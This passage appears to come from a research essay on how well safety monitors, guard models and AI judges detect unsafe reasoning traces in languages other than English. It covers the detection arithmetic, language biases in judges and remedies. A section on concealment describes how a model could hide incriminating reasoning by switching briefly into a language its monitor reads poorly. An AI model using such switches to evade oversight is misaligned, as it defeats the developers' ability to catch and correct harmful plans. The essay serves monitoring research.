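At the last step of monitoring, a reviewer who can't read Swahili depends on the translation or the monitor's explanation. Existing classifiers are not good at pointing to the evidence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the passages that three families of classifiers cited as evidence with those that stronger models picked out. On reasoning traces, the best classifier's overlap score was only 14.9%. Some of the mismatch could come from quoting more or less of the same passage, but a reviewer would still have little help finding the relevant sentence in a 200-sentence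 Swahili trace.

These losses multiply. Suppose language identification sends 90% of unsafe Swahili traces to the translator, the translator preserves the incriminating passage in 80% of those, and the classifier flags 90% of the translations that preserve it. The monitor then flags 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the unsafe traces. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 20% of these alerts, only about 52% of the unsafe traces lead to action.

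A monitor that misses misbehaviour in a trace could still catch it by checking the agent's actions. Deleting tests, for example, leaves evidence in the code. The trace matters most when the action looks harmless by itself, or when the developer wants to stop the action before it happens.

### What an English-only test hides

The share of all unsafe traces that a monitor catches is a weighted sum over languages:

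overall detection = Σ sᵢ × dᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of unsafe traces that are in language i, and dᵢ is the share of those that the monitor catches. A trace in several languages is classified by the language of its incriminating passage, so the coding agent's trace counts as Swahili.

Take a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe traces in the languages it reads well and 20% in all others. These rates are invented. If 5% of unsafe traces are in the other languages, overall detection is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5%. If 30% are, it falls to 69%. For every 1,000 unsafe traces:

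| Share in other languages | Caught | Missed | Missed in other languages | Other languages' share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 865 | 135 | 40 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 690 | 310 | 240 | 8.7% |

A test that uses only English traces gives 90% in both cases. That figure is correct for English, but the test measures neither the 20% nor the share of traces it applies to.

The monitor's alerts also understate the share of unsafe traces that are in languages it reads badly. In the second row, these languages account for 30% of the unsafe traces but only 8.7% of those the monitor catches. A developer who uses alerts to decide which languages need attention would conclude that these languages aren't much of a problem. To find the real share, the developer would have to review a random sample of traces in each language, including traces the monitor passed as safe.

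The language mix of ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to sᵢ, which is a share of unsafe traces rather than of all traces. If 2% of a model's traces are in languages the monitor reads poorly, but those traces are five times as likely as the rest to be unsafe, they make up about 9% of unsafe traces.

False alarms limit how far a developer can compensate for missed traces by making the monitor more sensitive. In a test where nearly half the traces were unsafe, the best classifier in *TRACE* missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. If only 100 of 100,000 traces were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 86 correct alerts and 15,800 false ones. Few organisations could have people check that many alerts, and even fewer could if hardly any of their staff read the languages the traces are in.

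### Safety classifiers by language

Developers often use guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Wu and colleagues tested 18 of them on prompts, traces and answers. They collected responses to 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of which were unsafe, from two small reasoning models and from versions of those models edited to suppress refusals. Three larger models then labelled each part of 5,000 responses by majority vote.

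The 18 guard models had average F1 scores of 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for traces. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Traces are probably harder to classify because most guard models were trained on prompts and answers, and because a trace can discuss a dangerous idea at length before rejecting it.

The results also differ by prompt language. These are some of the scores on traces:

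| Guard model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| GPTSafeGuard-20B | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 73.8% | 81.1% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 82.8% | 88.5% |

All 18 guard models scored higher on traces from Chinese prompts, by about 6 points on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that guard models are generally better at judging Chinese content, which is surprising for models built mainly for English. The comparison doesn't really support this conclusion, because the two groups contain different prompts and the Chinese ones may just be easier to judge. LlamaGuard-3-8B also did better on the Chinese group, although *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, classes it as an English-only model.

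Differences between languages in the share of unsafe traces could also explain part of the gap. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe traces and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones. Its F1 score is 81% if 46% of the traces are unsafe but 84% if 60% are, even though its error rates are the same. Comparing the rates of missed unsafe traces and false alarms in each language would avoid this problem.

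Wu and colleagues grouped the traces by the language of the *prompt*, so their results also don't show how well guard models read Chinese traces. One of the four models that produced the traces, Qwen3-8B, often reasons in English whatever the prompt language, so some traces in the Chinese group may be in English. Translating each trace into the other language and keeping everything else fixed would isolate the effect of trace language.

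Tests on text other than reasoning traces suggest that guard models do worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English, where the best model reached an F1 of 98.6%. It calls such English scores a "deceptive ceiling" for low-resource languages. *X-Guard* (2025) reports that its own guard model, tested on about 65,000 non-English items, caught 65% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe ones.

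Developers of guard models recognise the problem to varying degrees. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that English benchmarks "cannot certify that the learned boundary transfers across languages", and also tracks its results on multilingual tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers English, Chinese and many other languages, but for one test of harmful prompts it combines 30 of them into a single average. Such an average can hide a serious failure. A classifier that scores 85% in 28 languages and 30% in the other two still averages 81%.

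*BabelSafe* covers 13 language settings, including Arabic, Turkish and two varieties of French, but none of its languages is low-resource. Low-resource languages have the least data for testing a monitor as well as for training one. Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in these languages, because models sometimes rely more on their traces there, which would make the lack of testing a more serious problem.

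### Judges that favour some languages

A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to monitor traces by rating each one. Such AI judges are more flexible than guard models, but they tend to score text in lower-resource languages more generously. Zhou and colleagues measured this bias using the same responses professionally translated into 22 languages. They tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which score responses to guide a model's training.

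All eight judges gave significantly different scores to different languages. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom.

Researchers typically test an evaluator by giving it a good and a bad response to the same prompt and checking whether it prefers the good one. This test would not detect an evaluator that ranks the two correctly in every language but gives both higher scores in Ukrainian than in English. The difference becomes a problem once a developer sets a single score threshold for all languages.

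The effect can be large. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the responses to safety prompts correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse of two responses took the premise for granted. It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

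A threshold that is strict in English and lenient in Ukrainian will let more harmful Ukrainian text through. Some of the extra acceptances are correct, though, because half of the responses are the better ones in their pairs, so the difference in how many responses pass doesn't measure the difference in how many harmful ones pass.

A monitor can use a separate threshold for each language, but it must first identify the language, which is difficult with mixed text. Zhou and colleagues set thresholds for English and Hindi so that half of the responses in each language would pass. They then scored the prompts that wrapped Hindi content in English. The language identifier mistook many of these for English, so the system often applied the more lenient English threshold, and 75% passed.

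The bias might work in the opposite direction for a monitor that rates how suspicious a trace is. In this study, a high score meant a good response, and the models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text. If uncertainty makes judges lenient, their suspicion ratings will be too low in Hindi, and the monitor will miss unsafe traces. If uncertainty pushes judges towards higher numbers regardless of what the scale measures, the ratings will be too high, and the monitor will raise false alarms. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking the same judge to rate the same traces for both safety and suspicion.

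*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also concludes that developers should validate both an AI judge and the way they prompt it in each language before using it, especially for content moderation. But low-resource languages get little attention in research on AI judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages tested in only eight. Under a stricter definition of low-resource, only 13 papers included even one such language.

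Some evidence suggests that the strongest models have less trouble with low-resource languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test of harmful requests with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers differed by no more than 1% between high-resource languages and a low-resource group of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A model that recognises a harmful request in Swahili can probably recognise harmful reasoning in Swahili too.

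This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Refusing a short request is easier than finding one bad step in a long trace. If an AI judge scored the answers, it may also have been more lenient in the low-resource languages, which would make the gap between languages look smaller. Developers often monitor a strong model with a weaker, cheaper one. Oversight depends on how well the monitor reads the trace's language, and particularly on whether the monitored model reads and writes that language much better.

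### Accidental switching and concealment

A monitor that can't read a passage will miss it whether the model switched languages by accident or to hide something. The reason for the switch still matters for estimating how many unsafe traces the monitor will miss. Accidental switching, which can result from training data or from rewards for correct answers, doesn't depend on which languages the monitor reads, so a developer can measure how often it happens and use that rate to estimate overall detection.

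A model hiding its reasoning would choose a language that the monitor reads badly. A larger share of unsafe traces would then be in that language, and overall detection in the invented example would fall towards 20%. Past samples of harmless traces would not predict this change. The language switching that researchers have documented does not look like concealment, but they have also tested whether models can control their traces when asked.

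OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the best-known test of this ability. The researchers added instructions about the trace to questions from existing benchmarks, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to each sentence. They tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The leading models followed the instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Models often wrote in the trace that they were not following the instruction, then continued not to follow it.

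Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One small model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concludes that this ability is currently unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring, and says it will report controllability scores in the system cards for its leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

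None of OpenAI's example instructions concerns the trace language, and models seem to have much more control over language than over most other properties of a trace. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu et al., 2025) tested six open-weight models with six types of instruction. On average, the models followed 15.6% of instructions about the trace. No model followed an instruction to write the trace in capital letters or as structured data. But every model followed more than 27% of the instructions to reason in a particular language, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them.

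The language scores slightly overstate how well the models follow instructions about which language to reason in. English was one of the seven languages that the instructions could name, so around one in seven probably asked for the language the model would have used anyway. The test was also small, with only about 50 language instructions out of 300. Probably only one or two of those 50 combined French with an AIME problem, so R1's perfect score doesn't necessarily conflict with its failure to reason in French on AIME problems when Qi and colleagues asked it to.

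Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared 12 newer and older open-weight models on eight instructions, one of which was to reason in Spanish. The questions were mostly easy ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1. For Spanish, the score is the share of the reasoning that was in Spanish, according to an AI judge, and the last column is the average of the model's eight scores:

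| Model | Spanish | All eight instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 0.33 |

A low overall score can hide a high score for language. Qwen3.5-27B wrote almost all of its reasoning in Spanish when asked, although it never managed to avoid a forbidden word. Newer models are not consistently better or worse at reasoning in a requested language. Qwen's scores rose sharply between releases, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.88 for an updated R1 to 0.74 for V3.2 and 0.18 for V4-Pro.

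Most monitors can probably read Spanish, so a model's ability to reason in Spanish does not in itself threaten monitoring. Van Deventer and colleagues found that models with more control over the style of their traces, including the language, often had traces that were easier to monitor. These correlations come from only 12 models. The researchers also apparently measured monitorability on ordinary traces, not on traces written in another language, so the correlations can't show whether switching languages makes a trace harder to monitor.

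To hide a plan by switching languages, a model would have to choose a language that the monitor reads badly and still reason well enough in it to carry out the plan. Doing both is currently difficult, because the languages monitors read worst tend to be those with the least training text, and models lose the most accuracy when they reason in them. A model that can't solve a math problem in Swahili probably can't plan a complicated cyberattack in it either.

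This protection is weaker for short switches, because a model could work through a hard problem in English and use Swahili only for the few sentences that reveal its purpose. The protection also depends on the model being about as bad at Swahili as the monitor, which may not last if models improve faster than monitors. A useful test would be to instruct models to reason in English but put one specified fact in Swahili or Yoruba, then check both the final answer and whether a monitor notices the fact.

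### Comparing the remedies

The most urgent remedy is to test monitors separately in each language, because otherwise developers can't tell whether the other remedies are working. A small test can reveal a large failure. With 50 unsafe traces in Swahili, a monitor that catches 90% would flag about 45, and one that catches 20% would flag about 10. But distinguishing a catch rate of 85% from one of 90% takes nearly 700 unsafe traces in each language.

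The harder part of testing a monitor is obtaining realistic traces. Translating unsafe English traces is quick, but the translations may be easier to read than the Swahili a model writes, which can be repetitive or mixed with English. Prefilling would produce more natural examples, which fluent speakers could label. Developers should also test English traces in which only the incriminating sentence is in another language. Testing can still miss languages that nobody thought to include, and it can't predict which language a model would choose if it were trying to hide something.

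A multilingual monitor is the most direct solution. It avoids translation errors and can handle mixed-language text without first identifying the language. A small guard model is cheap enough to run on every trace, but its quality probably varies a lot by language. If the results in *ROK-FORTRESS* carry over to monitoring, a leading model would perform more evenly across languages, but running one on every trace could cost nearly as much as running the model it monitors. A compromise is to use a small monitor for most traces and a stronger one for any trace with passages the small one may misread. This fails when the small monitor misreads a passage without flagging it.

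Translating traces into English lets developers keep a monitor they have already tested, and reviewers who read only English will need the translations anyway. The main drawbacks are the extra computing and the delay, which matters if the monitor has to stop an action before it happens. Translating only the difficult passages would reduce both. In problem solving, Kang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by translating only the questions that a model had misunderstood. The same approach might work for monitors, but a monitor can misread a passage without showing confusion. Keeping the original next to the translation would at least let a fluent reader check important cases.

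A monitor can flag unexpected languages without understanding them, and doing so takes little compute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar rule in its test of whether people can follow a trace. An AI judge scores legibility from 0 to 4, and a trace in a different language from the prompt gets 0. The researchers assume that the user who wrote the prompt will be the first person to check the trace. On hard benchmark questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum score, despite occasional switches to Chinese.

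The rule makes sense for users but can give the wrong result for overseers. If a user asks a question in Swahili and the model reasons in English, the trace scores 0, even though an English-speaking reviewer could read it. If the model reasons in Swahili, the trace can score 4 even if nobody overseeing the model can read it. A developer's monitor should therefore check whether the trace is in a language the monitor reads well, not only whether it matches the language of the prompt.

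False alarms are the main weakness of this approach. In tests by Li and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in most of its responses to Chinese mathematics problems, so a monitor that flagged every switch would flag most of the model's ordinary work on such problems. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* notes that mixing languages is normal in African contexts, so a strict rule could also subject many African users to extra scrutiny for writing as they usually do. Flagging only whole sentences in an unexpected language would reduce false alarms but miss shorter switches.

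The cost of an alert also depends on how the developer responds. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if rerunning the model is cheap. When a trace switches into a language the monitor can't read, the developer could reject it and generate another that opens in English. This is much cheaper than human review and would deal with most accidental switches. But the new trace may not contain the reasoning that made the old one dangerous, so developers would need to keep the rejected traces and have someone read a sample of them.

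The last option is to read the model's activations instead of its text. In principle, this could detect a harmful plan whatever language the model writes in. The Frontier Model Forum says that interpretability methods may eventually replace trace monitoring but "do not yet meet this bar". These methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. Language affects activations too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found a weaker internal signal of harm in low-resource languages, and the solvability probes that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained were less accurate in Greek than in English. A developer who replaced an English-only text monitor with an activation monitor tested only in English could therefore still miss harmful plans in other languages.
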